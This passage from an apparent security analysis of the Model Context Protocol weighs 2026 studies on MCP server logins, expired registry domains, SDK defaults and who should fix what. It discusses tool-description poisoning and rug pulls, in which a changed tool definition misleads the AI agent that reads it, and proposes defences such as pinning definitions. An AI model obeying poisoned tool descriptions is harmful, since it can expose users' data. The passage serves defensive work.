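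None of these results shows whether a host detects a changed tool definition, keeps servers apart or checks the `iss` parameter. A company can find out with a harmless test server. An administrator approves a tool, changes one sentence of its description and sees whether the host prompts for approval again. They can also set up a login that returns the wrong issuer, which the host should reject. They should repeat both tests after each major update, since hosts change quickly.

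### Inside companies

A scan of the public internet can't show a company's private registry, its list of approved servers or what its gateway blocks, but Zhou and colleagues provide useful indirect evidence. After removing duplicates and invalid entries, they had 699 servers left to consider, and company access controls kept them out of 316 (45%).

Requiring a login protects a server but makes it harder to check from outside. In Sohail's sample, 63 of 76 servers required a login before listing their tools, so a company would need an account to scan those tools' definitions for poisoning. All seven servers he could scan passed, but that is too few to estimate how common poisoning is.

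In September 2026, OX Security published an analysis of 15,465 servers listed in three public registries. More than 2% of the 5,095 hostnames no longer pointed to a machine, and some of the domains were for sale. A buyer could get a valid TLS certificate for such a domain and receive whatever old installations still send there. OX also warns that nearly 16% of the hostnames pointed to machines outside the United States. This matters to companies that must keep their data in the country, but it doesn't indicate that a server is unsafe.

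Companies may also have good reasons not to require OAuth everywhere. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) gives the example of a data warehouse that supports OAuth and an automation system that accepts only a fixed API key. Some requests come from an employee and should use that person's permissions, while others come from a scheduled program with its own account. A gateway can handle these differences in one place. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists several such gateways and scanners, though the list doesn't show how many companies use them.

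Astrix, OX and Trend Micro all sell security products, which is a reason to read their findings carefully. But their results aren't always more alarming than academic ones. Trend Micro reported that only 4.1% of suspected flaws were exploitable, while university researchers found a flaw in every server they tested.

### Who should do the work?

The argument for relying on *server authors* is that only they can fix their own code. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of known MCP flaws, identifies poor input checking as the most common cause. It advises developers never to pass a client's input straight to the operating system, and to log every tool call with its arguments. But many authors are individuals working in their spare time. When Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, some developers fixed theirs within a day, others didn't reply for weeks, and some had abandoned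 projects that were still running.

The same study argues that the protocol's maintainers could achieve the most by closing gaps in the specification, because developers left to make their own security decisions keep repeating the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues want the specification to require server-side PKCE checks and limits on return addresses. This would settle arguments about who is responsible for a flaw. It would do less about badly checked inputs, and Huang and colleagues attribute caller identity confusion to server code, not to the specification. Stricter rules also have no effect on servers whose developers ignore them.

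Defaults reach those developers too, which is why Padilla wants SDKs to require OAuth for remote servers unless the developer turns it off. *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of SDKs and not Meta's similarly named tool, tested 32 public TypeScript servers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All of them accepted malformed web addresses in the handshake, a flaw the study had already found in the TypeScript SDK. The flaw is minor, but a good SDK default would spread to servers in the same way.

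*Hosting platforms* have similar influence. On Smithery, 95% of the servers Sohail reached required a login, compared with 50% elsewhere. A login the platform adds for everyone probably explains much of the difference, though careful developers may also prefer such platforms. But a single mistake by the platform can expose thousands of servers, as the leaked Fly.io token at Smithery did in 2025.

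Registries could record changes once for all users. Kraishan wants them to store each version of a server's tool definitions and to require new consent when the server's address moves to another host. Sohail suggests a public log of signed definitions, which would let a company check a server's tools before opening an account. Both ideas would make rug pulls harder to hide. However, a malicious server could give the registry a clean definition and send users a poisoned one, so the host application would still have to compare the two.

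Host makers are in the best position to check tool definitions, because the host receives every one. Shaikh and Montaruli ask clients to pin tool descriptions. They also recommend scanning the descriptions, but scanning rejected fewer than half of the attack scenarios in their tests. A host can start pinning definitions without waiting for a new specification or for thousands of server developers to act. The host can't inspect a remote server's code or repair its login, but pinning takes little work and protects users of every server, so it seems the best place to begin.

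*Users* should choose the servers and decide what data each may receive, because only they know details such as which company provides their email and which invoices are confidential. In its reply to OX, Anthropic also holds the user responsible for everything that follows an "always allow", which is harder to defend. The employee in OX's test gave that approval after seeing a request for one harmless file. A host could limit the approval to that file or its folder and ask again when the server requests anything else.
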